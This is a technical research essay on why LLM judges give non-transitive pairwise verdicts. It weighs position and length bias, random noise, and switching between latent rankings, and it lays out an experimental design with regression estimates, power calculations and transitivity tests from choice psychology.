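In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young looked for switching in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, and collected several answers to each version.

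The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 65% violates the condition by 5 points but creates no cycle, while a rate of 40% violates it by 30 points and does create one.

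Random variation alone causes some violations of transitivity, so Chawla and colleagues compared the average violation with what a single noisy ranking would produce. They scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve on which a larger gap in scores never lowers the higher-scoring item's chance of winning. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve. The real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

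They also repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, and violations still exceeded the simulated level, so mixing prompts cannot be the whole cause. But keeping the order fixed does not remove position bias. Suppose items X, Y and Z have qualities of 0, 1.5 and 3, the model always sees them in that order, and position adds 2 to the log-odds of the earlier item. X then beats Y 62% of the time, Y beats Z 62% of the time, and Z beats X 73% of the time, which is a cycle.

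The pooled data are better for ruling out position bias because they give both orders equal weight. If the position effect is the same for every pair, the averaged win rate depends only on the difference in quality, and the condition holds. If the effect varies between pairs, the condition can fail. For example, with qualities of 4, 2 and 0, and a position effect of 1 on the neighbouring pairs and 5 on the outer pair, the averaged win rates are 0.84, 0.84 and 0.63. These violate the condition by 21 points but do not form a cycle.

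Label bias could also cause these cycles. The models answered with randomly chosen letters, but according to the published algorithm, each item in a pair kept its letter across all prompts and both orders. Like position bias, a preference for certain letters would help an item in one pair and hurt it in another, but swapping the order would not cancel it. The paper's main text lists label bias among its controls, but according to the appendix, the analysis focuses on prompts and order.

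The test also assumes that noise affects every item equally. *Utility Engineering* used a statistical model without this assumption, in which a single ranking can violate the condition. Suppose an LLM's values for A, B and C average 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. A then beats B almost always, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C only 63% of the time. The violations in these LLMs are therefore good evidence against a single ranking with uniform noise, but not against a single ranking in general.

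### How many rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each call uses one of up to five rankings. With ranking k, the chance that A beats B is

p_k = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(b_k − a_k))

Here a_k and b_k are the two items' scores in that ranking, and α_k is the probability that the model ignores the scores and picks at random. The overall chance is the average of p_k, weighted by how often the model uses each ranking (π_k). The effective number of rankings is

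exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k)

This is 1 if the model always uses the same ranking, 2 if it uses two equally often, and 1.38 if it uses one 90% of the time and another 10%.

The table shows the effective number of rankings on the moral dilemmas and the jokes. It also shows the excess violation, which is how far the average violation exceeded the simulated level, in percentage points. The excess is the median across the eight combinations of prompt and order. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.

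| Model | Rankings, moral dilemmas | Excess, moral dilemmas | Rankings, jokes | Excess, jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 | 3.49* | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 | 1.64* | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 3.9 | 1.88 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 | 3.12 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 1.7 |

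The effective number of rankings does not always fall as models get stronger. Gemma 4 31B, which is newer and larger than Gemma 3 12B, has fewer rankings on moral dilemmas (1.00 against 1.93) but more on jokes (3.12 against 1.00). OLMo 3 7B has an effective number of 1.00 on half-lives, but a single ranking does not necessarily indicate knowledge. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of a subject may produce one uninformative ranking.

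The size of the violations follows model size more closely. The rank correlation between total parameters and excess violation, calculated from the published figures, is −0.94 on city populations, −0.83 on jokes and −0.59 on moral dilemmas. With seven models, only the first two correlations are distinguishable from zero. Gemma 4 31B also has smaller violations than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. These results fit the claim that stronger judges are more consistent, but they come from the fixed-order tests, so weaker models may score worse partly because of their position bias.

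Some judges show excess violations on tasks where a single ranking is enough for them. The excess is 3.3 points for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas and 7.7 points for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. Something other than switching between rankings must cause these violations, and it could contribute to the others too.

When Chawla and colleagues withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But they fitted it to win counts pooled over prompts and orders, so some of the rankings may reflect different prompts. They acknowledge that no independent evidence confirms the rankings and that correlated noise could produce the same data. Their method also becomes less reliable when there are five true rankings, which makes values close to five, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89, hard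 to interpret.

When a model makes errors about particular items, it can look as if it is switching between standards. City populations have one correct order, but it took more than two rankings to describe the answers of four of the seven models. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city, 41st in its main ranking but third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of its choices. A judge could similarly produce different rankings without changing its criteria if it detects a mistake in an answer on some calls and misses it on others.

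### How much is ordinary noise

Calls to the same judge can also disagree at random. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini departed from their own majority verdicts 13.6% of the time on average. Their medians were only 4% and 6%, because most of the disagreement came from about half of the 29 pairs of answers, which were chosen to be close in quality. Two calls disagree with each other more often than these figures suggest, at least 18% of the time for each judge when calculated from the results for each pair.

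With random sampling switched off, the two judges' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between calls, but the paper uses "A" both for a particular answer and for whichever answer came first. If the verdicts refer to position, a judge that always picked the first answer would look perfectly consistent, and one that always preferred the same answer would look random. Zarei and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating identical prompts, and found that 1.6% to 14.9% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

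Noise on this scale is enough to create cycles. If a judge has a true ranking of three answers and each verdict contradicts it with probability e, independently of the others, the three verdicts form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). When e is 13.6%, the average for Yagubyan's two judges, the cycle rate is 12%. But the best and worst answers are usually easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. If the error rate is 3% for that pair and 13.6% for the other two, the cycle rate is 4%. This is similar to the rates in the studies that forced judges to choose between summaries or long answers, so noise alone could explain those cycles.

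### Settled verdicts and graded probabilities

Cycles almost disappear among verdicts that survive an order swap. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7% of such triples. Across the four triplets of models in the AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4-Turbo produced only two non-transitive patterns in the 1,138 cases where none of its three verdicts flipped. But Chawla and colleagues found significant violations almost everywhere they tested.

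These results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity by 5 points, but someone who looked only at settled verdicts would nearly always see the ranking A, B, C. Fifty items form 19,600 triples, so a test can detect average violations of a point or two, which would hardly affect a ranking of a few answers. The items also differ, since people can reasonably disagree about jokes and moral dilemmas, while a judge of news summaries can check them against the article.

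Keeping only settled verdicts would not hide strong cycles. A judge without position bias might choose at random, with equal probability, among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each time it compares a pair. Its verdicts on all three pairs would survive an order swap only 17% of the time, but 52% of the surviving triples would be cycles. For the judge that counts criteria, every triple would survive and the example above would always be a cycle. The low cycle rates among settled verdicts are therefore good evidence that neither mechanism often produces strong cycles, at least for these judges and answers.

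Position bias and random noise are therefore the main known causes of non-transitive verdicts from LLM judges. The other mechanisms might explain the small remainder, but it does not necessarily count against the bias claim. The three criteria in the first example could just as well be length, number of headings and confidence of tone, and the judge's verdicts would then form a cycle because it followed surface features. Feng and colleagues' test with fixed criteria does not show whether this happens, because it mainly reduced disagreement between the two orders of a pair.

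### Could a stronger judge be less transitive?

A stronger judge might notice more differences between answers, and so have more criteria that can conflict. This is conjecture, since none of these studies compared the number of criteria a judge used with its rate of cycles.

Using several criteria would probably produce few cycles. A judge with one criterion never cycles. If a judge compares three answers in pairs, choosing the one that wins on most of three unrelated criteria, and each criterion ranks the answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings give a cycle, or 5.6%. The rate is 6.9% with five criteria and never exceeds 8.8%, however many the judge adds. Real criteria tend to agree, since an accurate answer is often also a complete one, and this lowers the rate.

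A few results weakly support the conjecture. Of the four judges of summaries, GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdict with the order least often, but it produced 10 of the 13 cycles among their settled verdicts. Those 10 cycles make up 1.4% of its settled triples, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.5%. However, its verdicts also changed on about 15% of identical repeats, and that much noise alone would produce cycles in roughly 0.8% of settled triples. GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when it reasoned before its verdict. The reasoning might have led it to consider more criteria, but might also have led it to apply different criteria to different pairs.

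The two Gemma models show the opposite. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B appears to use three times as many rankings as Gemma 3 12B, but its excess violation is less than half as large.

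## How to test the bias explanation

Under the bias explanation, a weak judge has low sensitivity to quality (α in the simple formula for judges), but its position bias (β) and length bias (γ) need not be larger than a stronger judge's. A weak judge could also be less transitive because its biases are larger, its verdicts are noisier, or it applies different criteria to different pairs. Distinguishing these four explanations requires an experiment that varies quality, length and position independently and repeats every comparison.

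### Judges and answers

The judges should come from one model family so that their training differs as little as possible. The Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters would work. The range has to start low because Yang and colleagues found only one clear gain among Qwen3 judges, between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared the 8, 14 and 32 billion versions and found no steady gain in stability when the prompt changed. It excluded results where a judge's agreement with itself on repeats was below 0.90, which removed more results for the two smaller models than for the largest. That exclusion makes sense when studying prompt wording, but a test of whether weak judges are noisy must keep those results.

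Each question should have a checkable answer, such as a maths problem with a known solution. The researchers would write a correct solution, then plant one error in a second version and three in a third. They would write each version at two lengths, using padding that adds no information, so that length doesn't correlate with quality. That gives six answers and 15 pairs per question. A sixteenth comparison would be between the correct answer and a copy of itself. Running every comparison four times in each order would take 128 calls per question for each judge.

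Planted errors measure a judge's sensitivity only to the kind of error planted. A judge may catch arithmetic slips and still miss a weak argument, so the study needs a second type of material, such as summaries with planted factual errors. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), which also uses pairs with a known better answer, treats its quality ladder as a check on one specific target.

When the two answers are identical, any preference must come from position or from the labels, so the labels should be random on every call. A judge may notice the copy and behave oddly, though, so the study also needs differently worded answers of equal quality. If the judge may declare a tie, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* splits its preferences on such pairs into parts:

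preference rate = same answer wins in both orders + same position wins in both orders + ½ × (tie in exactly one order)

Suppose a judge sees pairs of equally good answers in both orders and picks a winner on 60% of calls. It might pick a winner in both orders on 50% of pairs and tie in one order on another 20%. If it picks the same position both times when it doesn't tie, that points to position bias. If it picks the same answer both times, that points to length or some other feature of the text. A judge that chose at random and never tied would pick the same answer twice on about half the pairs and the same position twice on the rest, so researchers also need to repeat identical calls to measure the noise and subtract it.

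They should also save every raw reply. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. If A is the answer shown first, a small model that often gets the reply format wrong will seem to have a position bias.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a weak judge with a strong one, assuming that only one explanation is true. One test uses pairs arranged in a circle (A shown before B, B before C, C before A). Position bias can produce a cycle of preferences that changes direction when the order within all three pairs is reversed, while a cycle caused by conflicting criteria keeps its direction. The researchers can assemble these circles from the judge calls they already have.

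| Test | Less sensitive | More biased | Noisier | Inconsistent criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted coefficients | α lower, β and γ equal | β or γ higher, α equal | All three lower by the same factor | All three equal, with larger unexplained effects for particular pairs |
| Identical answers: share of first picks | Equal | Further from 50%, if the bias is position | Closer to 50% | Equal |
| Equal quality, unequal length | Equal preference for length | Stronger preference, if the bias is length | Weaker preference | Equal on average |
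| Known quality gap: majority verdict flips with order | Up to wider gaps | Up to wider gaps, if the bias is position | Up to the same gap | Unevenly across pairs |
| Same prompt repeated | Less agreement on clear pairs, equal on identical answers | More agreement on identical answers, if the bias is position | Less agreement everywhere | Less agreement only if criteria change between calls |
| Circle of pairs, then reversed | Cycles change direction | Cycles change direction, if the bias is position | Cycles in either direction | Cycles keep their direction |
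| Both orders averaged over many calls, no ties | No cycles | No cycles | No cycles | Cycles can remain |
| The same averages with a tie threshold | Tie patterns possible | Tie patterns possible | Tie patterns possible | Cycles can remain, with or without ties |
| Correct reference answer supplied | Flips and cycles fall towards the strong judge's rate | Excess flips remain | Repeats still disagree more | Little change |
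| Fixed rubric supplied | Improves only if α rises | Little change | Little change | Cycles fall |

The tests in the two rows on averaged verdicts cannot separate low sensitivity, bias and noise, yet most published PNT figures come from such tests. The test with identical answers does much better because the answers don't differ in quality. In that test, a judge that is merely insensitive should favour the first position exactly as often as a strong judge does.

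Real judges may have several of these faults at once, so the coefficients are more useful than choosing one column. A weak judge with a third of the strong judge's α and twice its β would support both of the first two explanations, and the fit would show how much each contributes.

### Estimating α, β and γ

The calculation is simplest for a pair in which one answer is one step better than the other. The researchers have the judge compare the two answers in both orders when the better answer is one unit longer, and again in both orders when it is one unit shorter. The rates below are for an invented judge.

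| Better answer is | Judge picks it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First and longer | 85.8% | 1.8 |
| First and shorter | 76.9% | 1.2 |
| Second and longer | 45.0% | −0.2 |
| Second and shorter | 31.0% | −0.8 |

α is the average of the four log-odds, here 0.5. β is half the difference between the "first" average (1.5) and the "second" average (−0.5), or 1.0. γ is half the difference between the "longer" average (0.8) and the "shorter" average (0.2), or 0.3.

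In real data, some rates will be 0% or 100%, and their log-odds are infinite. A logistic regression on all the verdicts solves this, with quality difference, position and length difference as predictors and separate coefficients for each judge. Cai and colleagues trace order effects in the Bradley-Terry model to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. The regression must include position, because Liu and colleagues showed that leaving it out would understate a biased judge's sensitivity.

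The regression measures every coefficient relative to the random variation in the verdicts, so a noisier judge has a lower α even if it detects quality equally well. But noise shrinks β and γ by the same factor. If α falls and β does not, noise alone cannot explain the drop in α.

To test whether a judge's criteria are inconsistent, the regression needs another term. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) splits a judge's log-odds into effects of the item, the judge and a changed condition, such as an order swap or a new rubric, and estimates how much variation remains for each judge. Here the regression would give each answer its own score and each pair its own deviation from what those scores predict. Deviations that recur on repeated calls and in both orders would mean that the judge weighs some pairs differently from others.

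Researchers must test differences between judges directly. Yagubyan reports that the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini, a significant preference, and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini, which was not significant. A difference of four questions could easily be chance, so these results do not establish that one judge is more biased. Showing that two judges have the same β is even harder and requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* requires the same test for any claim that a stricter prompt leaves a judge's sensitivity unchanged.

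Ties complicate the estimate of α too. A judge told to declare a tie when in doubt will pick the better answer less often, even if it detects the difference as well as before. The main estimate should therefore come from forced choices. For a second run with ties allowed, Zarei and colleagues provide a useful breakdown of results: the shares of pairs with the same winner in both orders, opposite winners, a tie in one order only, and a tie in both.

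### Why the quality gap matters more than the cycle rate

The next table gives the expected cycle rate for three invented judges when each pair appears once, in a random order. The gap is the quality difference between neighbouring answers, so the best and worst answers differ by twice the gap.

| Gap | Strong judge (α = 1, β = 1) | Less sensitive (α = 0.2, β = 1) | More biased (α = 1, β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
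| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 23.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

A single cycle rate is not enough to assess a judge, because the rate also depends on the gap in quality between the answers. The strong judge has a rate of 15.6% when the gap is 1, and the insensitive judge has the same rate when the gap is 5. When the answers are equally good, all three judges have the same rate. A benchmark full of close answers would not show the difference between the judges, and neither would one where every gap is very large.

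The way the difference between judges changes with the quality gap identifies the cause. The difference between the strong and the insensitive judge rises from zero to 19 points at a gap of 2, then shrinks. Low sensitivity and strong position bias look almost identical up to a gap of 2, but the biased judge improves sharply once quality outweighs position, while the insensitive judge improves slowly. The study therefore needs some very wide gaps, which a leaderboard comparison of similar chatbots rarely provides.

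A judge that ignored quality completely would stay at 25% in every row. GPT-3.5-Turbo's flat PNT on AlpacaEval looks similar, but the models it judged there may have been too close in quality to reveal a weak sensitivity to it.

### Giving the judge a reference answer or a rubric

Models of different sizes differ in more than sensitivity, so comparing them always leaves some doubt. Researchers can avoid this by making one judge more sensitive without changing the model. Jayarao and colleagues describe two ways to do so: giving the judge a high-quality reference answer alongside the two candidates, or giving it a rubric that lists the criteria.

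If low sensitivity is the cause, the reference should raise the weak judge's α and leave β roughly unchanged, so both order flips and cycles should fall. For the insensitive judge in the table above, raising α from 0.2 to 1 at a gap of 2 would cut the cycle rate from 23.2% to 4.4%. If flips and cycles stay high even though the judge now identifies the better answer as often as a strong judge does, low sensitivity was not the main cause.

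The prediction applies to verdicts from a single random order. If verdicts are averaged and close scores count as ties, a reference that helps the judge could make PNT worse at first, because a judge that used to call all three pairs ties may now call two of them ties and pick a winner in the third.

A reference might also help without raising α. Jayarao and colleagues expect it to reduce variance and discourage preferences for verbosity, which would lower the noise or γ. The researchers should therefore refit all the coefficients with the reference in place. They should also run control prompts with an irrelevant reference of the same length, in case a longer prompt changes the verdicts by itself.

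Rubrics are a less clean test because they may help a judge notice errors but also hold its criteria constant, so an improvement could support either explanation. They can also introduce their own position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by checking whether a judge picks some positions in a rubric more often than expected if its choices were spread evenly. Shuffling the rubric's options and criteria between calls would keep that bias from accumulating across calls.

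There is little evidence so far on whether either intervention works for a weak judge. Xu and colleagues gave a checklist only to GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger of their two original judges. Its order consistency rose slightly on two of the three model pairs and fell on the third, from 476 to 440 of 805 instructions.

### A check on published answers

GPT-3.5-Turbo still had small preferences after its judgments were averaged over both answer orders. These preferences mostly fitted a ranking, and they could follow length or quality. Testing this requires no new answers, because AlpacaEval publishes the existing ones and anyone can measure their lengths. The four triplets contain nine different pairs of models, and judging all of them again in both orders would take 14,490 calls.

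The test still requires a quality label for each instruction that does not come from an LLM judge. Annotators could check answers for factual errors and unmet requirements, or the code could be run where the instruction asks for a program. Either would be better than human votes, because people may favour long answers too.

Pairs in which the better answer is shorter can show whether a judge follows length or quality. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preference favors the longer answer in clearly more than half of these pairs, it follows length more than quality. If it favors the better answer in clearly more than half, the claim that bias decides "instead of" quality is wrong for this judge. About 194 such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split in either direction, if each pair came from a different instruction. The analysis must include preferences inside the tie band, because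 most of this judge's averages fall there.

Weaker judges may well be favoring longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested 15 judges and found a strong verbosity bias in cheap ones and none in frontier ones. But without independent quality labels, its estimates rest partly on prior assumptions.

### How many instructions the study needs

Suppose the strong judge is non-transitive on 4% of triples and the weak judge on 8%, about the range that GPT-4-Turbo covered on AlpacaEval. If the judges saw different instructions, with one triple per instruction, each would need about 553 instructions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

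Both judges should see the same instructions, however, and then McNemar's test applies. It ignores the instructions on which both judges are transitive or both are not, and compares the two kinds of disagreement. If half of the strong judge's failures are also failures for the weak judge, the weak judge fails alone on 6% of instructions and the strong judge on 2%. The required number is

n = [1.96 × √0.08 + 0.84 × √(0.08 − 0.04²)]² / 0.04² ≈ 391

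Here 0.08 is the share of instructions on which exactly one judge fails, and 0.04 is the difference between the judges' failure rates. In a typical result, only the weak judge would fail on 23 instructions and only the strong judge on eight, which gives p = 0.011. If the two judges' failures were unrelated, pairing would not help, and the study would need 555 instructions.

Several triples from one instruction are not independent, because they share answers and often verdicts. The standard correction multiplies the number of triples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per instruction and ρ is the correlation between them. With an assumed ρ of 0.2:

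| Triples per instruction | Correction | Instructions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 391 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 157 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 94 |

Six answers form 20 triples, but these provide only about as much information as four independent triples. Treating all 20 as independent would lead to a sample of 20 instructions, which would leave the test badly underpowered.

Comparing judges takes more data when cycles are rarer. Telling a cycle rate of 1% from one of 2%, roughly the level after averaging without ties, takes about 1,570 instructions with one triple each, or 376 with 20 triples each. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a comparison of two judges on one triple could easily miss this twofold difference.

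Four hundred questions would therefore be a reasonable size for the whole study, at 51,200 calls per judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran more than three times as many comparisons with each of their judges. Ranking six models by strength gives five pairs of neighbours to compare, so the researchers should either correct for multiple tests, as Yang and colleagues did, or plan a single test for a trend.

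### Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient

In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith turned their count of cycles into a coefficient of consistency for a judge who compares every pair among n items without ties:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of three-item cycles. T_max is the largest number possible with n items, which is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A set of judgments with no cycles scores 1, and one with T_max cycles scores 0.

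Their example was a dog choosing between six foods. Software documentation from the University of Tübingen reproduces the data. The dog preferred meat to biscuits and biscuits to apple, but apple to meat. This was one of five cycles out of a possible eight, so ζ is 0.375. Random choices would also produce five cycles on average among the 20 triples that six foods form, so this ζ is not evidence of even moderate consistency. The test against chance gives p = 0.51.

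The coefficient would suit the six-answer design, as long as readers compare it with the chance level of 0.375, not zero. The chance level depends on the number of items. For eight items, random choices average 14 cycles out of a possible 20, a ζ of 0.30. On the article where Mistral-Small produced 17 cycles in Gupta and Kumar's study, its ζ was 0.15, which is below chance.

The formula fails when ties are allowed, because there can then be more inconsistent triples than T_max. With four items, ζ could fall to −1. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* corrects this by calculating the true maximum with ties. Neither version accounts for how far apart the items are, so the coefficient has the same weakness as a raw cycle rate.

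### Tests from the psychology of choice

Repeated choices allow finer tests, because researchers can estimate how often A beats B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. It describes a judge with one fixed ranking who makes errors. A judge who switches between rankings must instead keep within the 200% limit on the three win rates in a circle, which psychologists write as the triangle inequality:

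P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied it to people who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. For up to five items, choice rates fit a mixture of rankings exactly when every such inequality holds. Six answers must meet further conditions. The two tests can disagree:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
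|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | Fits |
| 80% | 80% | 55% | Holds | Fails |

A failure of the triangle inequality is the stronger evidence that a judge's criteria are inconsistent, provided the rates average both presentation orders, because it rules out variation between calls as the only explanation.

Sampling error can push rates past these limits, so researchers need a statistical test as well as an index. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2015), Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter reanalysed an experiment whose original index had classed 18 of 30 people as intransitive. They compared models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model fits the data than another. A model that allows intransitivity fitted only seven people best, a transitive model fitted 14 best, and the other nine were unclear. A transitive model fitted three of the original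 18 best.

True-and-error models use repeated choices to separate noise from real cycles. If each answer is wrong with probability e, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In an example from *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023), 20% of answers change between repeats, so e is 0.113. Three choices made twice have 64 possible response patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns show how many people have truly cyclic preferences. In data from 220 students choosing between gambles, about 9% of sets of three choices were cycles, but the error-corrected estimate was only about 3%.

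If the model were applied to a judge, instructions would take the place of people. The repeats must show the two answers in the same order. Birnbaum swapped the two gambles between repeats, and doing the same with a judge would count its position bias as random error. Under the model, random errors can change at most half of the verdicts between repeats, but GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 73% to 83% of its verdicts when the order changed. A "true" preference in these models is only a systematic one, so a judge that always prefers the longer answer has a true preference and no error.

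### Results that would refute the hypothesis

The original hypothesis makes enough predictions to fail in several ways. Any of these results would count heavily against it:

- Smaller judges produce more cycles, but their α is no lower than that of larger judges once the model includes position and length.
- On identical answers, smaller judges pick the first position closer to 50% of the time, and all their coefficients shrink together. Noise would then be the better explanation.
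- A correct reference answer makes the weak judge as sensitive to quality as the strong one, and its single-order cycle rate barely falls.
- GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences follow independent quality labels when the better answer is shorter. The judge would then be detecting quality, with position bias hiding it.
- The weak judge's extra cycles keep their direction when all pairs are reversed, and they survive many repeated calls. This would refute the hypothesis as far as position is concerned, although the conflicting criteria could still be surface features.

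The claim that stronger judges are more transitive would itself be false if weak and strong judges had the same cycle rate at every quality gap. There would then be no difference for bias to explain.
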